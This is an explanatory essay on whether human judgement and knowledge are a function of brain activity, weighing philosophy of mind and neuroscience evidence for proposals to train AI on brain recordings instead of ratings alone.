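# Whether human intelligence is a function of brain activity, and what this means for AI that learns human judgement

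## What the claim says and the background needed to test it

Brain-trained AI is a proposal to train AI systems on recordings of human brain activity, alongside the text, labels and ratings that people produce on purpose. It rests on the assumption that what a person knows, values and judges is a function of their brain activity. If so, brain recordings might contain information about human judgement that people never write down.

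Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the assumption in three symbols. B is all of a person's brain activity over time. A is the actions an observer could see or hear, such as speech, writing and button presses. B* is the part of B that instruments record, and it approximates B. Donoso expects every voluntary action to originate in brain activity, and so treats A as a projection of B, meaning that B determines A but much of B does not show in A. Donoso calls this picture the generative brain principle.

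Taken to its limit, the principle implies that someone with unlimited recordings and a good enough decoder could reconstruct any sentence in an AI model's training text from the brain of the person who wrote it. *Human brain data* (Donoso, 2026) offers this as an unrealistic upper bound and sees little sense in pursuing it, because text is cheap and brain scans are expensive. Donoso's more interesting hypothesis is that B* may contain information missing from A. When a person chooses the next word of a sentence, the chosen word belongs to A, but the word they almost chose and their doubt about whether the sentence was going anywhere may leave traces only in B*. Donoso acknowledged in April 2026 that developers did not yet use such recordings to train large general-purpose models, and that the successes so far had come from narrower and smaller experiments.

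### What ratings leave out

The idea appeals to AI researchers because the usual way of teaching a model human preferences, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives the model only limited information about them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect people's preferences, typically by showing them two answers and asking which is better, and use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers earn high scores. Lambert credits RLHF with the success of ChatGPT, but now describes it as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks whose results a computer can check.

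Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the logic of RLHF to revealed preference theory, the idea from economics that an observer can learn what people want from what they do. In Donoso's notation, RLHF learns from A alone.

A choice between two answers is a very small piece of A. It shows which answer the rater prefers but not by how much, and Casper and colleagues give a small example of why this can matter. Suppose a rater always values one type of answer at 1. Another type gets a 10 in 40% of cases and a 0 in the other 60%, where the rater overlooks its merits. The second type averages 4 but loses 60% of comparisons, so a model that learns from comparisons will favour the first.

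People can give richer feedback, such as scores, corrections or written reasons, but Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much feedback conveys and how hard it is to collect and use. Different people use a scoring scale differently, corrections take effort and skill, and developers struggle to turn free text into a reward. Some information is also lost after collection. Lambert describes early projects that asked raters to mark on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, but kept only which answer was better for training.

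Donoso hopes that a recording of the rater's brain would restore some of the information that a button press leaves out, including how sure the rater was, how hard the decision felt, and which alternative came close. One of the two training methods in Donoso's paper adds a brain-derived term to the quantity that RLHF maximises.

Safety researchers have a broader motive. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) sets out eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer, including fine-tuning AI systems on brain data. It starts from the human ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what other people mean and cooperate. A machine that shared whatever produces these abilities might "do what we mean, not what we say". An essay in The Transmitter by one of the same researchers, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, makes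 the same case for a wider audience, but cautions that human brains also produce war and prejudice. Both texts therefore recommend copying only selected properties of the brain.

### What the instruments record

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to *Mind the gap*, a review of EEG technology. A neuron receives input through branches called dendrites and sends output along a fibre called the axon. When the input pushes the cell past a threshold, the cell fires. A voltage spike called the action potential runs down the axon and releases chemicals at the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. These chemicals make the receiving cells more or less likely to fire. A pyramidal neuron, the most common type in the cerebral cortex, averages about 7,000 synapses. "Neural activity" means the moment-to-moment spikes and their effects on receiving cells. The synapses, which vary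 in strength, are part of the brain's structure and can persist while the activity changes.

Electroencephalography, or EEG, measures voltage at the scalp, but it mostly misses spikes. *The Application of Electro- and Magneto-Encephalography in Tinnitus Research* explains that a spike is large but lasts about a millisecond, and that neurons do not spike closely enough in step for their spikes to add up. Arriving signals cause weaker voltage changes in the dendrites, but these last for tens or even hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to overlap and sum across many cells. EEG records that sum. It can follow events on a scale of milliseconds, but *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts its spatial resolution at only 10 to 20 millimetres, even with many electrodes.

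Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. When a patch of brain becomes more active, its blood flow increases more than its oxygen use, so the share of haemoglobin without oxygen falls and the scanner's signal rises. *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* describes this process. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood oxygen level-dependent". The method covers the whole brain, including deep structures, and locates activity far more precisely than EEG does, but it is slow and expensive, and the person has to lie still in a scanner.

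A BOLD signal is at best indirect evidence of neural activity. It follows the signals arriving in a region, and the processing there, more closely than the spikes the region sends out. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* cites experiments in which spiking fell without any matching change in BOLD. The link between BOLD and energy use also varies. *Task-evoked deactivations*, a study that compared BOLD with glucose use, reports that during a mental task glucose use rose in the posterior cingulate, a region towards the back of the brain, while BOLD there stayed flat or fell. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mismatch for oxygen use. A fall in BOLD therefore does not by itself mean that a region is doing less.

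### What makes something a function

Mineault and colleagues write that the human traits they admire are "a function of the architecture of the brain" and of its learning algorithms. In everyday speech, "X is a function of Y" means roughly that X depends on Y. In the stricter mathematical sense, a function is a rule that gives each input exactly one output, though different inputs may share an output.

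Suppose a person reads a chatbot's reply and judges it fair or unfair, and suppose, unrealistically, that their brain has only three possible states at that moment.

| Brain state | Judgement |
|---|---|
| 1 | fair |
| 2 | fair |
| 3 | unfair |

The table is a function from brain states to judgements, so anyone who knows the state can look up the judgement. It is still a function even though states 1 and 2 share a judgement. The sharing only prevents anyone from reading the table backwards, since a listener who hears "fair" cannot tell whether the brain was in state 1 or state 2.

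The table would no longer describe a function if a fourth row had state 1 on the left again and "unfair" on the right, because one brain state would then go with two judgements. No rule could then determine the judgement from the brain state alone, so something else would have to account for the difference.

A counterexample would be a single brain state that produces two different judgements, and these are harder to find than they seem. A person who calls a reply fair on Monday and unfair on Tuesday is not a counterexample, because their brain changed in between. Randomness does not provide one either, at least not directly. If neural events are partly random, the function might give each brain state a set of probabilities instead of a verdict, such as a nine in ten chance of "fair", and that is still one output for each input.

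A recording instrument can fail to distinguish between different brain states. If a scanner returns the same trace for states 2 and 3, the judgement is a function of the brain state but not of the recording, since one trace now goes with both "fair" and "unfair". Donoso's hypothesis, that B* holds something A lacks, does not follow from Donoso's principle, that A comes from B, because the hypothesis is a claim about instruments as well as people. The two therefore need separate tests.

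### Five claims

The assumption behind brain-trained AI can therefore mean at least five things, some much bolder than others.

The most modest claim, the dependence claim, is that two people, or one person at two times, cannot differ mentally without differing physically. Philosophers call this supervenience. The claim allows the physical difference to be in the brain, the rest of the body or the surroundings. It would be false if ripe tomatoes looked red to one person and green to another, even though the two people and their worlds matched atom for atom.

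The activity claim adds that neural activity alone, without the brain's stored structure, determines what a person knows and can do. Two people in dreamless sleep might have neurons firing in the same pattern, though only one of them speaks Portuguese. Their synapses would differ, which is consistent with the dependence claim, but their activity at that moment would not show which of them speaks it. The distinction matters because Donoso defines B as activity, whereas Mineault and colleagues write about architecture.

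Next comes the brain-only claim, that nothing outside the brain helps to fix what a person thinks and means. Two women in different towns have brains that match in every detail, and each thinks "the mayor is honest". They have the same skills and would give the same answers to the same questions, so activity might well fix everything they can do. Yet they have different mayors in mind, and one of them may be right while the other is wrong. If that counts as a difference in what they think, the brain-only claim fails. The dependence claim does not, because the towns differ physically. (Someone who rejects the activity claim can still accept the brain-only claim, by counting the synapses as part of the brain.)

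The readout claim is about B* rather than B. It holds that the recordings people can make keep the information that matters about thought, values and skill. Suppose the brain alone determines whether a reply seems fair, and that this judgement depends on which of two intermingled groups of neurons is active within a patch of cortex a few millimetres wide. Scalp electrodes sum activity over the whole patch, so they could record the same signal whichever group is active.

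The last claim, the training claim, is that an AI model that learns from such recordings gains human judgement that it could not get as well from behaviour. This could be false even if the recordings are excellent. Donoso, following Mineault and colleagues, says brain data would be useful when it costs less than behavioural data or when behaviour cannot provide the information at all. Hesitation, one of the hidden variables on Donoso's list, may meet neither condition, because researchers can measure it by timing people's responses.

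People tend to decide faster when they clearly prefer one option than when two options are nearly tied. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a standard psychological model of this pattern. In the model, evidence drifts with random jitter until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each option, and the person chooses that option. The drift speed, r, is the difference in value between the options. If each boundary is a distance of 1 from the starting point, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2r)), and the average decision time is tanh(r)/r.

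The better option wins about 99.8% of the time when a preference is strong (r = 3) and more than 99.99% of the time when it is twice as strong (r = 6), so the two are hard to tell apart from choices alone. But the average decision time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17 in the model's units. If the two choices count as +1 and −1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives r exactly.

Response times are easy to collect but noisy, because some people are slow at everything and some texts take longer to read. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) address this in *ResponseRank* by ranking response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from a single rater. In simulations, their method matched standard preference learning with 61% to 83% of the data. But the simulated response times were artificial, and Sawarni and colleagues also relied on synthetic and semi-synthetic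 tests, so it is still unclear how much response times would reveal about paid raters reading long chatbot answers.

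## What it means for the mind to depend on the brain

If two people could match atom for atom but differ mentally, the dependence claim would be false. The activity claim and the brain-only claim would be false too, because the two people would also have matching brains.

Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience, a term they took from ethics. In ethics, two lies cannot differ in whether they are permissible unless something else about them differs, such as what the liar intended. The entry on supervenience in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives this example, credits Davidson's 1970 paper *Mental Events* with bringing the idea into the philosophy of mind.

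### How dependence gives a function

Let P(x) stand for the complete physical state of person x at some moment, and M(x) for x's complete mental state at that moment. The dependence claim is then:

if P(x) = P(y), then M(x) = M(y).

Suppose a table lists every physical state a person could be in and, next to each, the mental state of someone in that physical state. A row would need two entries only if two people could be in exactly the same physical state but different mental states, which the dependence claim rules out. Each physical state therefore has exactly one mental state, no matter whose was recorded, and the table is a function f with M(x) = f(P(x)). Conversely, if such a function exists, two people in the same physical state must be in the same mental state, because f has one output for each input.

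P may have to include facts about more than the brain. The encyclopedia compares this to a dollar bill. A perfect counterfeit has ink in all the right places but is still counterfeit because of who printed it and where.

The word "cannot" is essential because a substantial claim has to cover people who could exist but do not. Probably no two people have ever been in exactly the same physical state, so a claim about actual people alone would be true, and f would exist, just because there were no matching pairs to compare. There is also a function from fingerprints to favourite songs, since no two people share a full set of fingerprints. *Supplement to Supervenience* (McLaughlin and Bennett, 2023) lists definitions that differ on this point. Weak supervenience compares individuals within one possible world, meaning one complete way things could have been, so each world may have its own table.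 Strong supervenience compares individuals across worlds, so the same table has to work for all of them.

Even the strong version only describes a pattern. A circle's area and radius cannot change without each other, but it makes no sense to say that each makes the other what it is. Someone who accepts that f exists still has to explain why it does, and very different theories of mind offer explanations.

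### Identity, causal roles and correlation

The simplest explanation of why the mind depends on the brain is that mental states are brain states. U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended this identity theory in the 1950s. On their view, a sensation is a brain process in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. The two descriptions refer to one event, and science discovered the second. If each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state, then two people in the same kind of brain state must be in the same kind of mental state, and two people with the same pain must share a kind of brain state. Dependence requires only the first of these. It allows many different physical states to go with the same pain, and critics of the identity theory argue that this happens.

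Functionalists identify a mental state by its causal role. Disapproval, for instance, might be whatever state results from reading an unfair reply and leads a person to complain about it. On this view, physical differences matter only if they change what causes what. Functionalism does not strictly require anything physical, since a functionalist could say that a ghost disapproved if it had a state with the right causes and effects. But most functionalists also believe that only physical things fill such roles in our world, and that belief commits them to dependence.

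Correlation is weaker than dependence. Coffee is correlated with alertness even though some people drink it and fall asleep, whereas a single true exception would refute the claim that the mind depends on the brain. Dependence also differs from causation, because a cause usually comes before its effect. A blow to the head at noon can cause a headache at one o'clock, but the headache depends on the person's physical state at one o'clock.

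Medical evidence shows that the brain affects the mind. Strokes can take away speech, and anaesthetics take away consciousness. But Descartes, who thought the mind was an immaterial thing that interacts with the body, could have accepted this evidence. An immaterial mind might work badly through a damaged brain, as a violinist plays badly on a cracked violin. Better scans would not settle the issue either. Jaegwon Kim, in a passage that Davidson quotes, points out that no observation could refute the identity of pain with a brain state without also refuting the correlation between them. The case for dependence therefore needs an argument as well as data.

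### The causal argument

Ney (2022), in *Overdetermination and Causal Closure*, describes one argument as the most compelling in most philosophers' eyes. David Lewis, David Papineau, Jaegwon Kim and Daniel Stoljar each developed a version. It has three premises:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental events have physical effects.
3. Physical effects do not routinely have two separate sufficient causes.

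Suppose a rater judges a chatbot's reply unfair and presses a button to say so. A chain of nerve signals and muscle contractions is enough to move her finger, but people ordinarily assume that her judgement moves it too. Either the movement has two separate and sufficient causes, as when two assassins fire fatal shots at the same instant, or the judgement is not separate from the physical chain. Double causes may occur occasionally, but it would be bizarre if every deliberate action had them. So the judgement is something physical, or at least supervenes on something physical.

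We need one more step to get from there to f. If two physically identical raters in identical surroundings judged the same reply differently, one calling it fair in their mind and the other unfair, the same physical causes would still move their fingers in the same way (or, if physics involves chance, give them the same chances of moving). The difference in judgement would therefore not affect anything they did. Anyone who thinks people act on what they judge has good reason to reject this case.

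Most of the dispute is about the first premise, which philosophers call the causal closure or completeness of physics. Papineau, quoted by Gibb, states it as "all physical effects are fully determined by law by prior physical events". Ney treats the argument as empirical, based on what science has learned since the Scientific Revolution. That evidence is strong but indirect. Ordinary chemistry and electricity explain how nerve cells fire, and no experiment has found a force that only minds exert, but nobody has traced every physical cause of a single deliberate act. Ney's paper answers an objection by Justin Tiehen, who argued in 2015 that the argument is at best circular. The worry is understandable, because someone who believes that immaterial decisions move bodies expects closure to fail in the brain, and evidence that it holds elsewhere will not persuade them.

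Dualists, who hold that the mind is not wholly physical, can object at any of the three points. Interactionists deny closure. They hold that some physical events have fundamentally mental causes (PhilPapers, *Causal closure of the physical*). Gibb sets out a dualist model that rejects one of the unstated assumptions behind Papineau's case for closure. If interactionists are right, physically identical raters could press different buttons because their immaterial minds differ, and f would not exist. Brain recordings might still be useful, since on this view a decision has to affect the brain before it can move a finger.

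Epiphenomenalists deny that mental events have physical effects. They think the brain produces pain and also makes the hand pull away from the stove, but the pain itself does nothing. An awkward result is that when someone says "that hurts", the pain is not one of the causes of the remark. Epiphenomenalism is still compatible with f, as long as the same brain state always produces the same experience.

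David Chalmers comes close to this position about conscious experience. His best-known argument concerns zombies, which Brown (2008) describes as operational duplicates of conscious people, but without conscious experience. Unlike a four-sided triangle, a zombie seems to involve no contradiction. Chalmers infers that zombies are possible, and therefore that the physical facts do not guarantee experience. Brown and many physicalists think the inference is spurious, because people can seem to imagine things that turn out to be impossible, such as water without hydrogen.

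Chalmers thinks there are no zombies in our world, because its laws of nature tie experience to physical processes, much as a law ties gravitational pull to mass. On this view, the laws could have been different, but given the ones we have, anyone physically identical to a conscious person is also conscious. PhilPapers calls this kind of dependence nomological, meaning that it holds wherever the laws of nature are the same, rather than metaphysical, which would mean that it holds in every possible world. The mind would therefore still be a function of the physical for every brain that anyone could scan. A zombie would also rate chatbot replies exactly as its conscious twin does, so at least behaviour would be a function of the physical even if zombies were possible.

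The remaining option is to accept that every deliberate action has two sufficient causes. If a law links judgements to brain events, their always occurring together is not a coincidence, as it would be if two assassins happened to fire at once. This reply saves dualism by assuming a lawful link, which is all that f requires. Physicalists could try to block the reply by strengthening closure, so that physical effects have only physical causes. But as *Causal closure principles and emergentism* observes of one such formulation, a closure premise can be so strong that it makes the premise about double causes redundant. Dualists would then have little reason to grant the closure premise. Of these replies, only the denial of closure allows physically identical people to judge differently.

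### Davidson's dependence without laws

Davidson held that the mind depends on the physical even though there are no laws linking the two for scientists to discover and use for prediction.

*Mental Events* starts from three principles that look inconsistent. The first is that mental events cause physical events and physical events cause mental ones. The second is that every case of cause and effect falls under a strict law, meaning one that has no exceptions and that nothing outside its terms can upset. The third is that no strict laws exist for predicting or explaining mental events. If a judgement causes a finger to move, the second principle requires a strict law, but the third seems to rule one out.

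Davidson's solution separates events from descriptions of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was also the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day caused the collapse. But we wouldn't expect a law connecting newsworthiness to collapsing bridges. The law applies to the event described as an explosion. Davidson argues that a judgement that moves a finger must likewise fall under a law that doesn't describe it as a judgement. Only physics promises a closed system of strict laws, so the judgement must also have a physical description, which makes it a physical event. Davidson called this position anomalous monism. It is "monism" because all events are physical, and "anomalous" because mental descriptions do not appear in strict laws.

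Davidson argues that there could be no strict law linking brain states to beliefs, because nobody can assign beliefs one at a time. Suppose someone tries to define, without mental terms, what it is for a man to believe there is life on Mars. Perhaps the man makes the sound "yes" when asked. But this counts only if he understands English, meant to make the sound and took it as an answer, and each of these conditions uses a mental term. Davidson compares this to measuring length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first has to be longer than the third, or the idea of length stops making sense. Beliefs and desires have to fit together too, but the standard is rationality. An interpreter looks for a reading on which the person is mostly consistent and mostly right, and revises it as more evidence comes in.

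If a rater marks a reply as unfair, and her later answers show that she took "unfair" to mean "hostile to the company", it makes sense to reinterpret her first rating. Davidson argues that this kind of adjustment has no place in physical theory, so a law that tied beliefs tightly to physical states would have to leave out the evidence that makes them beliefs.

Davidson admits that this is not a proof, and the Stanford entry finds gaps in every version of the argument it examines. For example, rules about people need endless qualifications, but so does the rule that striking a match lights it, and that doesn't rule out strict laws in physics. The theory also seems to contradict itself. If everyone in physical state p must believe that it is raining, then "whoever is in p believes that it is raining" looks very much like the kind of strict law it rules out. Davidson later suggested that the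 links between physical and mental properties hold only other things being equal. This avoids the contradiction, but if the links have real exceptions, mental states are no longer a function of physical states.

### A function that is only a list

Davidson's *Mental Events* allows that each mental description may have a physical description that fits exactly the same events. Writing out that physical description, however, might take "a lengthy and uninstructive alternation", a list of every physical state that fits, joined by "or". The function f would then exist, but no statement of it would be shorter than the full table. This matters for anyone who plans to learn f from data, whether or not Davidson's argument succeeds.

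Knowing that such a function exists helps little, as a small example shows. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible patterns. Suppose researchers have observed 1,000 of them and know whether each goes with "fair" or "unfair". There are 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, ways to label the other 24 patterns, and each gives a function that agrees with all the observations. For any particular unobserved pattern, exactly half of these functions give "fair". If researchers know only that some function is correct, a thousand examples give them no basis for predicting the next one. A real brain has so many possible states that almost every new one is a state nobody has observed before.

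Researchers also need some regularity to predict a new case, for instance that similar brain patterns usually go with the same judgement. They have to choose the right kind of similarity. Davidson borrows an example from Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are either observed before a certain time and green, or else blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, but that is no good reason to conclude that the rest are blue.

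Davidson wrote that if a certain kind of mental event has usually accompanied a certain kind of physical event, that is often a good reason to expect roughly the same again. He denied only that more physical detail could turn this rough rule into a strict one. The difficulty does not depend on his wider philosophy. Hemmo and Shenker argue in *A Dilemma for Davidson's Anomalous Monism* that mental kinds could be free of strict laws in the same way even if the identity theory is true, so a committed materialist has no guarantee of strict laws either.

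Rough rules may be enough for brain-trained AI. A reward model trained on button presses is also rough. But Donoso's principle that actions come from brain activity would hold even if f were a bare list, so researchers can't use it to show that the rules are good enough. They have to test a decoder on recordings it was not trained on.

### Whether brains judge anything

Max Bennett, a neuroscientist, and Peter Hacker, a philosopher, argue that people judge, know and decide, and that brains do none of these things. They call the contrary claim the mereological fallacy, the mistake of giving a part a property that makes sense only for the whole, as if an aeroplane's engines flew rather than the aeroplane. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) add that the student, not the student's brain, wakes up and notices what the lecturer is talking about. They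 regard "the brain thinks" as senseless and not merely false, because nothing a brain could do would count as behaving thoughtfully.

Daniel Dennett replied that scientists have good reason to extend these words to parts of the brain, because doing so helps them explain how people think. Drayson (2024), in *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction*, gives the example of psychologists who explain how a person does mental arithmetic by dividing working memory into parts, one of which stores and rehearses speech sounds while another handles visual information. Nobody supposes that the part rehearsing sounds is itself a person. Dennett thought it a surprising empirical discovery that parts of the brain do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing, jumping to conclusions", similar enough to justify using the same words. He thought a part of the brain could "sort of" believe things, as a young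 child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor without quite knowing what a doctor is.

Bennett and Hacker were not persuaded by Dennett. They argue that the child can point to her father's office when someone asks where the doctor is, but a piece of cortex cannot point at anything. They add that brains resemble oceans at least as closely as brain processes resemble believing, since both are grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. This is a weak reply, because Dennett's case rests on what the borrowed words help scientists explain, and nobody has explained much by treating the brain as an ocean. *Does the Brain Think?* (2022) proposes a compromise in which "the brain thinks" is a figure of speech and "brain" refers to the whole human being.

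Bennett and Hacker's objection to attributing judgements to the brain does not rule out using the brain to predict them. They accept that neural states can correlate well with a person's being conscious, and that people can derive information from a brain as they can from the rings of a tree. Similarly, a mechanic can inspect an aeroplane's engines and say whether it will fly. Someone who fully agrees with Bennett and Hacker could still train a decoder to predict a rater's verdict from her brain, provided they described the verdict as hers and not her brain's.

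Their argument does affect how anyone could build such a decoder. They argue that scientists cannot look for the neural conditions of consciousness until they agree on what behaviour counts as a sign of it. The same applies to doubt, one of the things Donoso hopes to find in brain recordings. To learn which recordings go with doubt, researchers first need cases in which people said they were unsure, hesitated or changed their minds. If the finished decoder labels a rater as doubtful and she sincerely denies it, more scans of the same kind will not settle whether she is doubtful, because researchers relied on other people's words and actions to decide what "doubtful" meant.

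## Brain activity and stored knowledge

A sleeping surgeon still knows how to take out an appendix, even if her dreams have nothing to do with surgery. This is an obvious problem for the activity claim, that neural activity alone determines what a person knows and can do.

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. He treated know-how as a disposition, a fact about what someone would do in suitable circumstances. A glass on a shelf is brittle because it would shatter if someone dropped it, and a sleeping surgeon is skilled for the same sort of reason. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued in 2001 that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Even if they are right, this does not help the claim that intelligence is a function of brain activity, since the sleeping surgeon also still knows that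 the appendix joins the large intestine.

A defender of the claim can answer that sleeping brains are still very active, and that some faint pattern of firing may preserve her surgical knowledge through the night. The best test of this answer would be to study people whose brain activity stops altogether and then starts again.

### Activity, history and wiring

Donoso's B covers brain activity over time, so it would include the years in which the surgeon trained. That makes it far more informative than activity from one night, but it may still leave something out.

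Two model neurons each have two inputs. Each neuron adds up the strengths of the synapses that receive a signal, and fires if the total is at least 1. In the first neuron, both synapses have strength 1. In the second, the strengths are 1 and 0.

| Signals that arrive | Strengths 1 and 1 | Strengths 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | silent | silent |
| first only | fires | fires |
| second only | fires | silent |
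| both | fires | fires |

If the second signal never arrives without the first, the two neurons always fire identically, even though they would respond differently if the second signal arrived alone.

Synapses also change for reasons other than firing, such as ageing, illness and drugs. Suppose a man learned a telephone number in 1990 and has not thought of it since. A complete record of his brain activity would include him learning it but might not show whether he still knows it, because the relevant synapses could have decayed without affecting his other thoughts.

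This is all consistent with Donoso's principle that actions come from brain activity. But the surgeon's knowledge also covers what she would do in situations that never come up, and that depends on the structure that produces the activity, meaning which neurons connect, how strong their synapses are and how readily each cell fires.

### Patients whose brain waves stop

Surgeons who repair the aorta, the body's main artery, sometimes have to stop the circulation completely. They first cool the patient, often to below 20 °C, so the brain needs much less oxygen. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded the EEGs of 109 patients during cooling. The brain waves broke up into bursts at about 24 °C and disappeared at 17.8 °C on average. These temperatures varied a good deal between patients, and only cooling below 12.5 °C or for more than 50 minutes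 guaranteed a flat EEG.

Brain waves usually return after deep cooling has flattened the EEG. *Intraoperative Electroencephalogram-Guided Deep Hypothermia Plus Antegrade and/or Retrograde Cerebral Perfusion* (Murashita and Pochettino, 2016) describes a surgeon who cooled each patient until the EEG was flat, then stopped the circulation for about 29 minutes on average. The EEG recovered normally in 135 of 141 patients.

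Brain activity could return without the knowledge a person had before. Percy, Widman and colleagues, in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, sent questionnaires to people with intellectually demanding jobs who had undergone the procedure, and to someone close to each of them, usually a spouse. A score of 3 meant "not much change" since before the operation. The average score was 3.01 from the 29 patients who replied and 3.00 from their relatives and friends. In a comparison group of 21 patients who had aortic surgery without circulatory arrest, the averages were 3.09 from patients and 3.03 from relatives and friends.

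Questionnaires can miss subtle losses, and 16 of the 45 patients who received one did not reply. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested patients directly in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*. They found that 22 of 59 deeply cooled patients had declined noticeably in at least one of five mental abilities four weeks after surgery. Patients who were cooled less did no better, so the deep cold was probably not the cause. With five abilities tested, some patients would also show a decline by chance. If the activity claim were true, we would expect patients to lose everything they had learned when the activity stopped, which is very different from a drop on one test.

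*Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* (Ross, Jan and colleagues, 2025) enrolled 36 patients and obtained nine usable EEGs. Six were flat while the circulation was stopped, and three showed slow delta waves. The researchers later interviewed 35 of the 36 patients, but only after each had scored above 8 on a ten-point mental test that includes questions such as the patient's date of birth. At least five of the six patients with flat EEGs must have passed this test, so they still had ordinary long-term memories after a period without detectable brain waves.

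A flat EEG does not prove that every neuron was silent, since scalp electrodes miss weak or scattered firing, and Ross and colleagues placed theirs only across the forehead. Still, it is much simpler to suppose that the brain's structure held the knowledge all along than that the remaining firing did. That firing would have had to preserve a lifetime of knowledge, including surgery, Portuguese and people's birthdays, while being too weak to register, and then rebuild normal activity as the brain warmed.

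### Forgotten memories in mice

Neuroscientists call the physical trace of a memory an engram. In mice, they can label some of an engram's neurons and switch them on later. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* summarises two founding results. Reactivating neurons that had been active while a mouse learned to fear a place was enough to bring back the fear, and silencing such neurons weakened it.

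A later experiment tried this on mice with amnesia. The researchers altered neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, so that any cell active during training would make a light-sensitive protein. They gave the mice electric shocks in a chamber, then immediately injected some with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells making new proteins and keeps fresh memories from stabilising. The others received salt water. When the mice were put back in the chamber the next day, the control mice froze in fear, while the drugged mice froze much less.

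The next day the researchers moved both groups to a harmless chamber and shone blue light into the labelled cells for three minutes at a time. Both groups froze equally often when the light was on, and neither froze when it was off. The light did not cause freezing in mice that had explored the first chamber without shocks. A day later the drugged mice went back to the first chamber and again showed amnesia.

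The researchers also found that labelled cells in the control mice had stronger synapses than neighbouring cells, and more dendritic spines, the small bumps on which many synapses sit. Labelled cells in the drugged mice had neither advantage. But in both groups, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next part of the hippocampus than to unlabelled ones. The researchers concluded that the pattern of connections may store the memory, and that stronger synapses help ordinary cues retrieve it.

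The light-sensitive protein is itself a lasting record, added by the experimenters, of which cells were active. The drugged mice might have remembered only because the protein marked the right cells. A further test makes this less likely. The researchers labelled the cells active in a chamber where nothing bad happened, gave the drug, and later shone the light while the mice received shocks. The mice then froze when they returned to that chamber, but not in a different one. Evidently, the sights and smells of the chamber could still activate the right cells without any light.

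Other kinds of forgetting seem to work similarly. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* reports that mice trained at 17 days old had forgotten their fear by adulthood, as young mice normally do, but froze at 63 days when light reactivated the labelled cells. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, light restored mice's ability to recognise another mouse they had met before losing sleep. In all these cases, an observer watching the animal's behaviour would have concluded that the memory was gone.

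### Keeping something in mind for a few seconds

Working memory, which holds a phone number for long enough to dial it, ought to be the best case for the claim that intelligence is a function of brain activity. On the traditional view, neurons keep the number available by continuing to fire. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites evidence that errors are more likely when this sustained firing weakens. *Sustained alpha oscillations serve attentional prioritization in working memory, not maintenance* describes the rival view that short-lived changes in synapses can hold the information while the neurons are fairly quiet.

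A well-known experiment by Wolff and colleagues seemed to support the rival view. Participants remembered the angles of two patterns, but had to use one before the other. A computer could identify the angle a person was attending to from the EEG, but not the one they were saving for later. When the researchers flashed an irrelevant image, the saved angle briefly became readable. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* compares the flash to a sonar ping whose echo depends on the hidden state of the network.

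In *Pinging the brain with visual impulses*, Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed the recordings and found the second angle in them before the flash. It was present in the strength of the alpha waves, a rhythm of about ten cycles a second, and also in the raw voltage in the sessions with the clearest signals. The first analysis had lacked the statistical power to detect it. The flash may have made the angle easier to read by reducing random variation.

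Magnetic stimulation provides somewhat better evidence for silent storage. *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory* (Fulvio and Postle, 2020) describes an experiment by Rose and colleagues in which the detectable trace of a memory fell to baseline and a single magnetic pulse revived it. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the pulse made the EEG more variable, as a computer model of synaptic storage predicts, but inconsistent placement of the magnetic coil could also have caused this. *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority* (Fulvio and Postle, 2026) reports a new experiment with 12 people in which a pulse also revived traces of items that the participants no longer needed, but slightly later.

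Recordings from single neurons also complicate the traditional view. In *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025) recorded 1,269 neurons as people tried to remember a tone. Among the neurons whose firing changed while people held the tone in mind, most fired less than before. This fits poorly with the idea that neurons maintain a memory by firing more, but a drop in firing is still a change in activity and could carry information about the tone.

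It is still unclear how much of working memory consists of brain activity. Even if all of it does, the surgeon's training must be stored outside working memory.

### What neuroscientists believe

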